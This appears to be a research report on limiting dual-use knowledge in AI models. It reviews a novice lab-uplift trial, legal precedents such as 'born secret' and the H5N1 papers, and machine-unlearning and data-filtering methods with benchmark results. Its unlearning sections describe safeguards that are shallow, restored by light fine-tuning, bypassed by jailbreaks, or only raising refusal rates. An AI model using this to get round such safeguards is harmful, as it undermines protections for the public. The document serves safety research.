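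Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work may convey some skills better than text. Over the eight weeks, people with access to the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

### What has changed since mid-2025

Hong and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against Brent and McKelvey than it first appears. Most of the novices failed despite having plenty of written guidance, but much of that guidance may have been wrong. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations with the models by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. If a novice fails after following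 bad instructions, that does not show that they would also fail with good ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025, so the trial's figures probably understate what current models could add. It is hard to say by how much, because beginners may not be able to follow the more accurate advice.

Several scientists at SecureBio have taken Brent and McKelvey's side. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) complain that "tacit knowledge" has become a label for any know-how a laboratory requires, and they warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience for protection. Their warning is compatible with the trial, because a barrier that stops 94% of novices in eight weeks is substantial but still inadequate protection if a single success could be catastrophic.

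Automation could also reduce the skill a user needs. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. The person making the request needs less practical expertise, though people with that expertise built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of its breakdowns. According to Turner, the AutoDNA work doesn't show that novices could use such a system for anything dangerous.

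### Concept, instructions or help with problems

A definition anyone can look up in an encyclopedia provides almost no uplift, even when it is essential. The novices in the trial had to learn what the tasks meant before they could begin, but both groups could do that with a search engine.

Detailed instructions best explain the uplift that Hong and colleagues measured. The clearest gain was in growing cells, and the participants' conversations show that they got step-by-step instructions for it. In assembling DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and participants with models asked for supplies sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Procedures were also available online, so the models probably helped by finding a suitable one and adapting it to the task.

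Troubleshooting help could become more important than instructions. A model can respond to a description of one person's failed experiment, which a web page cannot, and the Virology Capabilities Test suggests that models have a good deal of knowledge about such failures. The trial gives little sign that the novices obtained this knowledge in 2025. About 60% of participants with access to models uploaded images for the models to examine, but those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Because participants used the same models for instructions and troubleshooting, the trial cannot measure the effects of each separately.

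## How do law and science separate ideas from instructions?

American legislators tried to separate harmless ideas from dangerous instructions in nuclear physics in 1945, and officials have since tried to do the same for weapons exports, influenza research and AI. They have asked how specific the information is, whether it is already public, what the person sharing it intends, and how directly it leads to harm.

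### "Born secret" and the hydrogen bomb article

In December 1945 Senator McMahon introduced a bill to control atomic energy. According to Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, the first draft left "basic scientific information" unrestricted and restricted only "related technical information". Legislators struggled to separate the two. Congress decided that atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science were largely inseparable, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted nearly all information about them.

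Most government information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials is secret from the moment it exists until the government releases it. This doctrine, known as "born secret" or "born classified", rests on the assumption that a new discovery might be too important to leave uncontrolled while officials assess it. It also covers private individuals, so, as Quist points out, someone could create a secret without having the security clearance to possess it.

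The doctrine's main test came in 1979, when a freelance writer, Howard Morland, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editor argued that citizens needed such information to debate nuclear weapons. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's facts. The department replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government went to court, though it did not argue that Morland had seen classified documents.

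Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, granted a preliminary injunction that stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb while the case continued. He thought the article was probably not a "do-it yourself" guide, because a country needs a large, sophisticated industry and many skilled people to make a hydrogen bomb. But he found concepts in the article that were vital to the bomb and that he could not find in public sources. He thought they might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get a bomb sooner. To show how much a simple idea can matter, he described an elementary oversight in French work on chain reactions in the late 1930s that other physicists took about a year to notice.

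Warren went further and wrote that "once basic concepts are learned, the remainder of the process may easily follow." This is hard to reconcile with his own remarks about industry, or with the four years Soviet physicists needed to copy the first American atomic bomb from a detailed description. His narrower claim is more plausible, because a concept can shorten a search even if most of the work remains. He thought even a short delay mattered with a weapon this destructive.

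The two sides also disagreed about how much was already public. The magazine maintained that any diligent person could find everything in the article. The government answered that only a small part was available, in scattered places, and that collecting public facts could produce a secret. Warren largely agreed with the government, and stressed the skill Morland had needed to recognise which facts mattered. The House Committee on Government Operations concluded in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that Warren's decision was based on how Morland compiled and analysed the information, not on the individual pieces.

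Warren then compared the possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. His comparison of the two mistakes is a strong argument if publication makes catastrophe appreciably more likely, but a judge could use it to suppress almost anything remotely connected to a terrible weapon.

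No higher court decided whether he was right. The government gave up after other newspapers published the secret information, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and *The Progressive* printed the article in November.

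The Department of Energy told Congress that the law had been effective, because judges had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey replied, "It didn't suppress the information." The House Committee on Government Operations also asked why the government had confirmed that Morland's work was accurate by trying to suppress it. In a 1975 case about leaked secrets, an appeals court had already observed that readers treat rumours as unreliable but believe an official who is in a position to know.

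The born-secret doctrine is still law, although the government has since made it harder to apply to private work. Regulations from 1998 require the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary to personally make each decision to apply it to such work. Quist dates the first of these decisions to 2001, when the Secretary restricted information about a laser process for separating isotopes.

### What schools commonly teach

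American arms export rules avoid some of this difficulty by classifying information according to its purpose and whether schools teach it. The current definition of technical data, reproduced in eCFR's *Technical data*, covers information required to design, make, operate or repair military equipment, such as blueprints and instructions. It excludes "general scientific, mathematical, or engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities", information in the public domain and "general system descriptions" of military equipment. A lecturer can therefore explain to foreign students why wings produce lift, but a manufacturer would usually need a licence to send them the drawings for a fighter's wing.

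This test is easier to apply than the distinction Congress attempted in 1945. An official can check textbooks and course catalogues to see whether a principle is general and commonly taught, without having to decide whether it is dangerous. The reasoning is presumably that restricting such principles would obstruct education without keeping much from a foreign government.

The arms rules' exclusion is less helpful with advanced or unusual teaching, since a principle may be general without many universities teaching it. The Commerce Department has separate rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. According to the Research Foundation for SUNY's *Export Control Exclusions and Exceptions*, the exclusion in those rules depends on where the teaching happens. Information taught in a listed course is exempt, but may lose that exemption if a teacher passes it to a foreign national outside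 class. The arms rules depend on the subject matter instead, so a specialised lecture could be exempt under one set of rules and not the other.

Training foreigners to design, build or use military equipment may need approval even if the trainer relies only on public sources, according to UMBC's *Export Control Definitions and Commonly Used Phrases*. It makes sense to treat training differently from the public information itself, because a trainer can choose the relevant facts, correct a student's mistakes and answer questions.

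At least one teacher has asked a court to limit these rules. In a 1996 case, Peter Junger submitted a draft order, *Preliminary Injunction*, that would have stopped officials from requiring him and his students to register or obtain a licence before disclosing information. The draft does not show how the court ruled, but it shows that the exclusion for ordinary teaching had not reassured every teacher.

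### Publishing the conclusions without the methods

In 2011 American officials tried to separate an idea from its instructions in two scientific papers. The papers were about H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had produced modified viruses that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a substitute for humans. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee, to review the papers before the journals *Science* and *Nature* published them.

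The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions (the idea, in Bostrom's terms) without the "methodological and other details that could enable replication" (the data). Its members reasoned that governments needed to know the virus could become transmissible between mammals, so that they could prepare, but that the details might help someone make such a virus.

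In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) convened 22 people, who read both the full and the redacted papers. Some observed that knowledgeable scientists could work out what the editors had removed, because the research methods were not new. The published conclusions would have given those scientists much of what the redaction was meant to hide. General readers could have learnt only the conclusions, but they were never likely to repeat the experiments.

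Removing the details also removed much of the benefit of publishing, because laboratories that monitor wild flu viruses could use the specific mutations to recognise dangerous changes. The board had hoped that the government would give such laboratories secure access. But nobody had settled who would qualify, who would run the system, or how laboratories all over the world would keep the information confidential. The participants agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers, given how urgently health agencies needed the results. They agreed less about what to do instead. According to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, the NSABB's chair, Paul Keim, and the American official Anthony Fauci did not support publishing in full.

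*Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2013) describes two legal complications. Countries had agreed to share flu samples in return for some of the benefits of the research, and some might have stopped sending them if the United States restricted the results. American export rules also exempt "fundamental research", but generally only if the government doesn't require a security review before publication. Requiring a review could therefore have made the work subject to export controls, and a scientist might then have needed a licence to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same laboratory.

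In March 2012 the board changed its position and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further clarification. NSABB (2012) stated the general principle that scientists should be free to communicate information unless someone could "directly" misuse it to create "a significant and immediate risk". NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) added a second ground for restriction, covering risks so great that no benefit could justify them.

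The reversal shows how much the test left to judgment. The majority concluded that the data in both papers were "not immediately enabling", while the minority thought that those in Fouchier's were "immediately and directly enabling". They differed partly over how dangerous the modified virus was. The original recommendation may still have been right when the board made it, since the authors later revised their papers and the board received new data and a classified security briefing.

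CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies* reports that both papers appeared in full in May and June 2012. *Nature* announced that it would not consider removing key details from future papers. The government began reviewing research projects earlier, before they produced a manuscript. Gottron and Shea report that the National Institutes of Health examined 785 projects that used the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and identified ten as research of concern. The advantage of early review is that nobody has circulated the results yet, but reviewers have to predict what an experiment will find.

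### Information that is already public in a similar form

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, gives most weight to what people can already find elsewhere. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and managing "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

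The definition excludes risks from information that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. If a chatbot repeats an encyclopedia's account of nuclear fission, any resulting risk falls outside the definition. A developer can't rely on the exclusion merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. An analysis by the California Legislature lists an exemption for information from models among the amendments to the bill.

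This is close to the idea of uplift, since a model adds little danger by repeating what a reader could easily find. But the act does not define "substantially similar form", and the phrase raises the same problem as Morland's article. In 1979 the government argued that most of his information was "not available to the public in this form", even though some of it was available in pieces. A model may also produce something that exists nowhere else when it collects facts from fifty obscure papers and explains how they fit together, or when it works out why one person's experiment failed.

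The exclusion limits the risks that developers must assess and report under the act, but it does not govern what their models answer. Developers can still refuse requests that involve other risks, using their own, often similar, tests. There is little public record of how well the exclusion works, and the state's first annual summary of safety incidents is not due until 2027.

### When the concept itself is sensitive

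Specificity is a useful test only if an author can remove the dangerous details and leave a harmless concept. In the *Progressive* case, the judge was worried about the concepts themselves, so leaving out measurements would not have removed his objection. In the flu dispute, specialists could have restored some of the missing details. The test still works for something like a fighter jet's wing, because a student can understand the principle and still be very far from having the drawings.

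The publisher's intent is an even weaker guide when the audience is the general public. The Atomic Energy Act prohibits people from disclosing information if they have "reason to believe" that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The magazine's editor said he was "totally convinced" that the article would benefit the country. Warren still found that the magazine had reason to believe the opposite, and linked this finding to how much of the article was not yet public. If a concept is dangerous enough, a court can conclude that anyone who publishes it had reason to expect harm, so the test adds almost nothing to the judgment that the concept is dangerous. Intent is more informative when a person chooses the recipient, for example by sending reports to a hostile government.

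Directness can still distinguish between concepts, because it depends on how much a reader would have left to do. But officials have used the word differently. Warren called the harm from Morland's article "direct, immediate and irreparable", although a country would have needed an entire industry to act on it. The NSABB's majority required much more usable help. By that standard the article would probably not have been "immediately enabling", though the board might still have restricted it as a risk that no benefit could justify. Directness alone also can't determine what to restrict. The warning about bleach and ammonia leads to harm more directly than Morland's article did, yet health departments are right to print it.

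Prior publicity is the most dependable of these tests for a concept in an introductory textbook, since nobody has to separate the concept from the instructions to apply the test. Withholding the explanation would inconvenience students and protect very little. Floyd Abrams, a press lawyer, similarly told the House Committee on Government Operations that the government could not take already public material and have it "rebottled as a secret". The test doesn't help with a new concept, because someone must still decide whether to make it public at all. It is also uncertain for a concept that people could piece together from public sources but nobody has explained in one place.

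## Can a trained model be made to forget harmful uses and keep the concept?

Researchers can make a trained model worse at harmful tasks, but most of their methods also damage some harmless knowledge of the same subject. Many tests miss this damage because they mainly measure knowledge of unrelated subjects.

### How unlearning changes a model

The researcher keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and gives a working copy text from the forget set and the retain set. Training then changes the working copy little by little to reduce the sum of the forget and retain terms, which researchers call losses. Many methods also multiply the retain loss by a number, α, which sets how much it counts:

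L = L_forget + α · L_retain

A large α protects harmless knowledge, and a small one favours forgetting.

Methods differ mostly in the forget loss. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget texts. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) instead changes how the model represents those texts internally. As a model reads, each layer of its network turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, which the next layers use to work out what should follow. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, give RMU's two losses, which in slightly simplified notation are:

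L_forget = average over forget texts of Σ ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain texts of Σ ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

M_new(t) is the working copy's list of numbers for token t, and M_old(t) is the frozen copy's. The double bars and the small 2 stand for squared distance, and Σ adds up these distances over all the tokens in a text. The researcher picks a random direction, u, before training starts, and c sets how far along u the target lies.

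The forget loss therefore pulls the representation of every token in a hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, which leaves the later layers with little useful information. The retain loss penalises any movement away from the original representation of a harmless text. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Adaptive RMU, a variant that replaces the fixed c with a distance that depends on the size of the original representation.

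### Why the two losses conflict

The two losses cause no trouble if the model represents harmful and harmless texts very differently. Suppose instead that it represents a token, such as "virus", by exactly the same list of numbers, h, in a hazardous research paper and in a school lesson on vaccines. Training cannot then move one without moving the other. If the token appears equally often in both sets, the total loss is lowest at:

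h_new = h + (c·u − h) / (1 + α)

No value of α gives both full forgetting and full retention. With α = 1, the new representation lies halfway between the original and the meaningless target, so the lesson is damaged as much as the hazardous research paper. With α = 9, the representation moves only a tenth of the way to the target, which leaves both the lesson and the paper nearly intact.

Real models represent a word differently in different contexts, so the overlap between harmful and harmless uses is usually partial, and training can exploit the remaining difference. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Niccolò Ronchetti gives three reasons to expect a lot of overlap. Harmful and harmless work in a field uses the same technical vocabulary. A model's early and middle layers mostly process words and general meaning, while the purpose of a request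 becomes clearer in later layers. Networks also store more features than they have dimensions, so even unrelated features have to share dimensions. Ronchetti bases these reasons on earlier research and did not measure how close the harmful and harmless representations are.

### WMDP and the loss of school virology

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual test of unlearning on dangerous subjects, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. A public test of truly dangerous knowledge would help to spread that knowledge, so the questions cover proxies for it. Experts wrote them about things a person would learn before the dangerous knowledge, things close to it, and single components of it.

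Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish, and used them to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for hazardous knowledge. Models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. This supports the proxy, though both sets came from the same writing process, and answering a multiple-choice question is very different from carrying out an attack. The proxy questions are deliberately closer to ordinary science than the real hazards are, so a model that forgets the proxies is likely to lose more ordinary science too.

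An early version of the paper tested a method called CUT, which pushes the model's representations of hazardous text towards those of a novice. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%. Guessing would give 25%. The model's overall score on MMLU, a broader set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

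That average obscured large drops in virology and computer security, the subjects nearest to the forget set, while scores in college biology and college computer science changed little. Li and colleagues concluded that the method had removed introductory knowledge of virology and computer security. This was a mistake by their own standard, since they wanted to keep basic facts such as that ransomware is a type of malware.

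The choice of retain set may explain part of the loss. Li and colleagues had collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but found that CUT worked better with general text from Wikipedia. With closely related texts, the model tended to relearn what they were trying to remove. The Wikipedia text avoided this, but provided little signal about which parts of virology to keep. They did not attempt unlearning for the chemistry questions because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

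The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions and introduces RMU in place of CUT. According to its abstract, RMU also lowered WMDP scores while maintaining general abilities in areas such as biology and computer science.

Later tests of RMU have been less favourable. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B. RMU cut the model's score on the WMDP biosecurity questions from 68.3% to 34.5%. Its overall MMLU score fell by less than two percentage points, but its score on high-school and college biology fell by nine, from 76.8% to 67.8%. So accuracy can fall much more in general biology than it does overall, even though general biology is further from the hazard than virology.

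Atil and colleagues found that RMU often had almost no effect. They combined forgetting and retained knowledge into a single score, which is zero if the model's general knowledge falls to the level of guessing. RMU raised this score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B, but only from 0.27 to 0.28 on Olmo3-7B, and left it unchanged on Llama-3.1-8B (0.29) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.30).

The two results for Llama-3.1-8B are hard to reconcile unless RMU is very sensitive to its setup. Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 combinations of settings and used harmless biology texts as the retain set. Atil and colleagues used Wikipedia text and found that the best value of α varied substantially between models. A single figure for RMU's effect therefore means little without the settings used.

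### ConceptGuard's paired uses of a concept

None of these tests measures whether a model can lose the harmful use of a concept and keep a harmless one. Kale and Harris designed ConceptGuard, released in August 2026, to test this directly. It contains 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign examples covering 68 concepts. The most common are cybersecurity (302 pairs), social engineering, or manipulating people into giving away information or access (219), and disinformation (103).

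To build it, they started from an existing collection of harmful prompts and answers that GPT-3.5 had written. GPT-5 tagged each prompt with a general concept, and two graduate students supervised the work and merged narrow concepts into broader ones. For each harmful example, GPT-5 wrote a benign question about the same concept and an answer of similar length. The harmful answers form the forget set, and the benign ones form the retain set.

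Kale and Harris tested Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen-2.5 (3, 7 and 32 billion weights). They first trained each model on both sets so that it would reliably produce the harmful answers. They then applied one of four unlearning methods, each with a retain loss: RMU, gradient ascent, SimNPO or UNDIAL. SimNPO directly penalises the model for assigning high probability to harmful answers. UNDIAL trains the model to match its own predictions, but with the harmful words made less probable.

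An AI judge scored the answers to benign questions for helpfulness and the answers to harmful questions for harmfulness. The separation score is the difference between the two:

separation = helpfulness − harmfulness

For Llama-3.1-8B, RMU scored 0.52 − 0.21 = 0.31 and gradient ascent scored 0.22 − 0.08 = 0.14. A model that Kale and Harris trained only on the benign examples scored 0.67 − 0.05 = 0.62.

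| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| After training on harmful and benign examples | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| Same, then gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Same, then SimNPO | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Same, then UNDIAL | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Same, then RMU | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Original trained on benign examples and refusals | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
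| Original trained on benign examples only | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent made the model as harmless as it was originally, but also removed most of its helpfulness. RMU kept far more of the helpfulness but left about a quarter of the harmfulness that the first round of training had added. RMU had the best separation of the four methods on three of the four models, and its scores rose with the size of the Qwen model, from 0.26 to 0.37 to 0.53.

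The 0.62 is a useful target, but it comes from a model with some harmful knowledge. The original Llama had learnt from an enormous amount of text, some of it presumably about fraud and hacking, and its developer had trained it to refuse harmful requests. The score shows that a model can answer benign questions about these concepts well without giving harmful answers, but it doesn't show whether the model could give them under pressure.

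Training the original model on benign examples and refusals also gave better separation than any of the unlearning methods. Kale and Harris warn that the comparison is unequal because this version received extra training in refusing the harmful prompts. This training also does not remove any knowledge from the model.

### Why the same concepts were hard for every method

Kale and Harris concluded that separation depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. Their rankings of concepts support this, but their average scores do not, because RMU did far better than gradient ascent. On Llama, encryption, social engineering and telecommunications were the three best-separated concepts under all four methods, and automation was always among the worst three. On the smallest Qwen model, anonymity and social media were always in the top three, robotics and surveillance were always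 in the bottom three, and automation was in the top three under three of the methods.

The paper does not establish why. Four methods with different forget losses had trouble with the same concepts on a given model, so the cause probably lies in something the methods share. It may be partly the text, since some benign examples may resemble their harmful partners more closely than others do. The models must also matter, because automation was easy on one and hard on the other even though both used the same text. They learnt from different data and were trained differently on what to refuse, so they may represent the same concept differently.

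Chance may explain some of the pattern, especially for concepts with few examples. Kale and Harris describe their results as averages over three runs in one part of the paper and as single runs in another, so it is hard to judge how stable the rankings are. They also used the same settings for every model without tuning them, and RMU's varying results on WMDP suggest that tuning could have changed the scores.

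ConceptGuard has other limits as evidence about dangerous knowledge. It leaves out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so it covers fraud and disinformation but no catastrophic topics. GPT-3.5 generated the harmful answers and GPT-5 the benign ones, so a model might learn to distinguish their styles instead of the two uses. Many of the benign examples are about defence or education, which is only one kind of harmless use. The benchmark also measures only a model's answers, not whether the capability has gone, so a model that had just learnt to withhold harmful answers could score very well.

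### Damage to questions on unrelated subjects

Some of the harm from unlearning has nothing to do with shared concepts. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when one prompt contains both material the model should forget and material it should retain. Its example of a question that belongs in neither the forget set nor the retain set is whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is made from botulinum toxin, which someone could also use as a weapon, so it is unclear how a model that has unlearned biological weapons should answer.

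Most of BLUR's tests are simpler than that. They pair a question the model should no longer be able to answer with an unrelated one it should still answer, such as a question about Harry Potter followed by one about Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*. Hu and colleagues measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question reappeared. After gradient ascent on the WMDP texts, the score was 0.23 when they asked the harmless question alone and 0.06 when they paired it with a hazardous one. For Harry Potter, the score fell from 0.31 to 0.14.

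Part of this drop may come from asking two questions at once. Hu and colleagues do not report the same comparison for the original model, whose answers would probably also change somewhat. In another test, which avoids this problem, they took ordinary multiple-choice questions, for example in abstract algebra, and replaced one wrong answer with a term from the forget set. A model treated with RMU lost about 11 percentage points of accuracy, while models treated with the other methods lost very little, and some improved.

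Algebra does not depend on virology, so shared knowledge cannot explain RMU's result. RMU more likely scrambles the representation of certain words wherever they appear, which disrupts the rest of the question. BLUR is good evidence of this kind of imprecision. But most of its combined questions pair unrelated subjects, so it is much weaker evidence about whether a model can keep a harmless use of the concept it is supposed to forget.

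### More selective changes

RMU pushes a token's whole representation towards one target, whatever that representation contains. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) identifies this as a weakness, because different pieces of knowledge lie in overlapping parts of the representation. CRISP, a method from Ashuach and colleagues, tries to change only the parts that carry the knowledge to be removed.

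CRISP uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a representation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as "viral disease". CRISP looks for features that are active much more often and more strongly in the forget texts than in the retain texts. It then trains the model to suppress those features on forget texts while keeping its representations of retain texts unchanged. A third loss, based on a small set of ordinary sentences about the field, helps the model keep writing coherently.

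On Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP reduced accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions to 30.9%, compared with 34.5% for RMU. Accuracy on biology was 74.1% after CRISP and 67.8% after RMU, down from 76.8% in the original model. CRISP's advantage was much smaller in cybersecurity, where it reduced accuracy on the WMDP questions more than RMU did but left the model slightly worse at school and college computer science.

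CRISP's gain was in biology, a neighbouring subject. Ashuach and colleagues did not separately test virology, where CUT had done the most damage. They did test whether the models could still write fluently about topics such as genetics and infection. On a scale from 0 to 2, the original Llama scored 1.24, CRISP 0.77 and RMU 0.56. Given the start of an ordinary sentence about how viruses reproduce, the RMU version produced a string of repeated words, while the CRISP version continued sensibly. CRISP therefore does less damage than RMU near the forget set, but still clearly weakens the model there.

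Ronchetti's Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, from October 2026, starts from the harmless side. It gives the model benign questions from the same field and records which directions its representations mostly vary along. It then filters every change to the weights so that the change has no effect along those directions. If V holds the benign directions, the filter and the new weights are:

P = I − V·Vᵀ

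W_new = W + ΔW·P

Here W is the old weights and ΔW is the change that would make the model forget. If a representation h is made up entirely of benign directions, P·h = 0, so W_new·h = W·h and the layer's output does not change. In the late layers that Ronchetti changed, the benign directions took up only about 8% of the space on average, which seems to leave plenty of room for forgetting.

Ronchetti tested the method on ConceptGuard's pairs, so the results do concern harmful and benign uses of the same concept. On Qwen3.5-4B, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and it went on answering every benign question. But these figures count whether the model complied, not whether its answer was right, and it had answered every benign question before unlearning too. (For the same reason, Ronchetti's separation scores are not comparable with Kale and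 Harris's.)

The model retained nearly all the knowledge it was meant to forget, with its accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions falling only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The method made almost no difference on SmolLM3-3B, which rarely refused beforehand. This suggests that the method works mainly by bringing out an existing tendency to refuse. On Granite-4.2-3B, the cybersecurity score fell further, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but the overall MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. When Ronchetti protected more of the benign directions, Granite recovered some of both its general and its hazardous knowledge.

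So the gain near the boundary applies to how readily the model answers, but not to the knowledge it contains. Ronchetti acknowledges this limit and did not compare the method directly with RMU.

### Keeping one subject and forgetting the rest

In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) avoid having to list harmful knowledge by choosing one field to keep, either medicine or mathematics, and making the model forget everything else. They use text generated by the model itself as the forget set, on the theory that it reflects whatever the model knows. The forget loss pushes the model towards treating every possible next token as equally likely, while ordinary training on questions from the chosen field preserves that knowledge. When the model's predictions on a request are close to random, the system returns a fixed refusal.

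With medicine as the chosen field, OLMo-2-7B's average on four medical tests fell only from 50.6% to 47.5%. It gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of one set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), down from 29.2%. But the model could no longer do much outside medicine. Its score on grade-school mathematics problems dropped from 71.3% to 0.4%, and its MMLU score dropped from 44.2% to 23.1%, no better than guessing.

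This may suit a hospital that wants an assistant for medical questions only. It does little to separate harmful and benign uses of a concept, because it only separates medicine from other fields. The main results include no separate test of harmful medical questions, such as how to misuse a drug, and training on medical questions might well preserve the knowledge needed to answer them. Sasaki and colleagues also found that the model could still answer some health and biology questions from outside the medical data, because it represented them similarly to that data. The gain therefore holds for harmful requests far from the chosen field, but is unproven for those close to it.

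The forgetting was also shallow. After further training on 400 ordinary examples, the model gave unsafe answers to about 40% of attacks. Much of the harmful knowledge must therefore have remained in the weights or been easy to rebuild.

### Is the knowledge shared, or are the methods crude?

When unlearning damages harmless knowledge, the reason may be that the harmful and harmless uses depend on the same knowledge, so no method could remove one without the other. It may also be that the method is crude and destroys knowledge that a better one would preserve.

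There is good evidence that crude methods cause some of the damage. RMU made models worse at algebra questions that happened to contain a term from the forget set. CRISP removed more hazardous biology than RMU and preserved more ordinary biology, so at least some of the ordinary knowledge RMU destroyed could be separated from the hazardous knowledge. Two teams also got very different results with RMU on the same Llama model, which suggests that poor settings account for part of the failure.

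The evidence for shared knowledge is weaker, because each piece has another explanation. Li and colleagues found that harmless biology texts helped the model relearn hazardous material, as one would expect if the two overlapped, but Ashuach and colleagues later used such texts successfully. On ConceptGuard, all four methods did poorly on the same concepts, which could reflect overlap in the model or a weakness the methods share. Granite lost general knowledge as it lost hazardous knowledge, but it lost so much that the method may simply have damaged the model.

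A network may also store two subjects together even when understanding one doesn't require understanding the other. Ashuach and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that an automatic tool had labelled as being about flowers, but that was also active in texts about how viruses reproduce. They could not tell whether the feature mixed the two subjects or the label was too narrow. If it did mix them, suppressing it might make the model worse at describing flowers, even though describing flowers requires no knowledge of viruses. A better method could in principle separate such subjects.

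For some concepts, though, no better method would help. A model cannot warn people against mixing bleach and ammonia without knowing that the mixture gives off toxic gas, which is the one fact a malicious person would need. A developer can at most train the model to answer differently depending on why someone seems to be asking, which leaves the knowledge in place.

The harmful skill may be easier to separate from the concept for phishing and SQL injection, since a model could know what they are without being able to produce a convincing message or a working attack. One clear case of a model losing the harmful skill while keeping its introductory knowledge of the subject would show that the two are separable in that model's weights. Repeated failures would not prove them inseparable, because another method might work. Training a model from the start without the harmful texts is a more direct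 test, since any understanding it has of the concept cannot have come from those texts.

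## Can a model be trained without the harmful knowledge in the first place?

A developer can leave a subject out of a model's training text, and the model will still learn most of the material related to it. The main experiments left out medicine, viral proteins, and weapons-related biology. These are broad subjects, so the results are weaker evidence about whether a model can learn a concept without learning one harmful use of it.

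### How data filtering works

The developer first collects examples of what the model should not learn, along with harmless texts on similar subjects, and uses them to build a filter. The filter may be a list of keywords, a classifier, or both. The developer runs it on all the training data, removes whatever it flags, and trains the model from scratch on the rest. In an experiment, researchers also train an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data, so that they can attribute differences between the two models to the removed text.

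A filter can miss harmful text or remove harmless text by mistake. Researchers measure these errors with recall and precision:

recall = harmful texts removed / all harmful texts

precision = harmful texts removed / all texts removed

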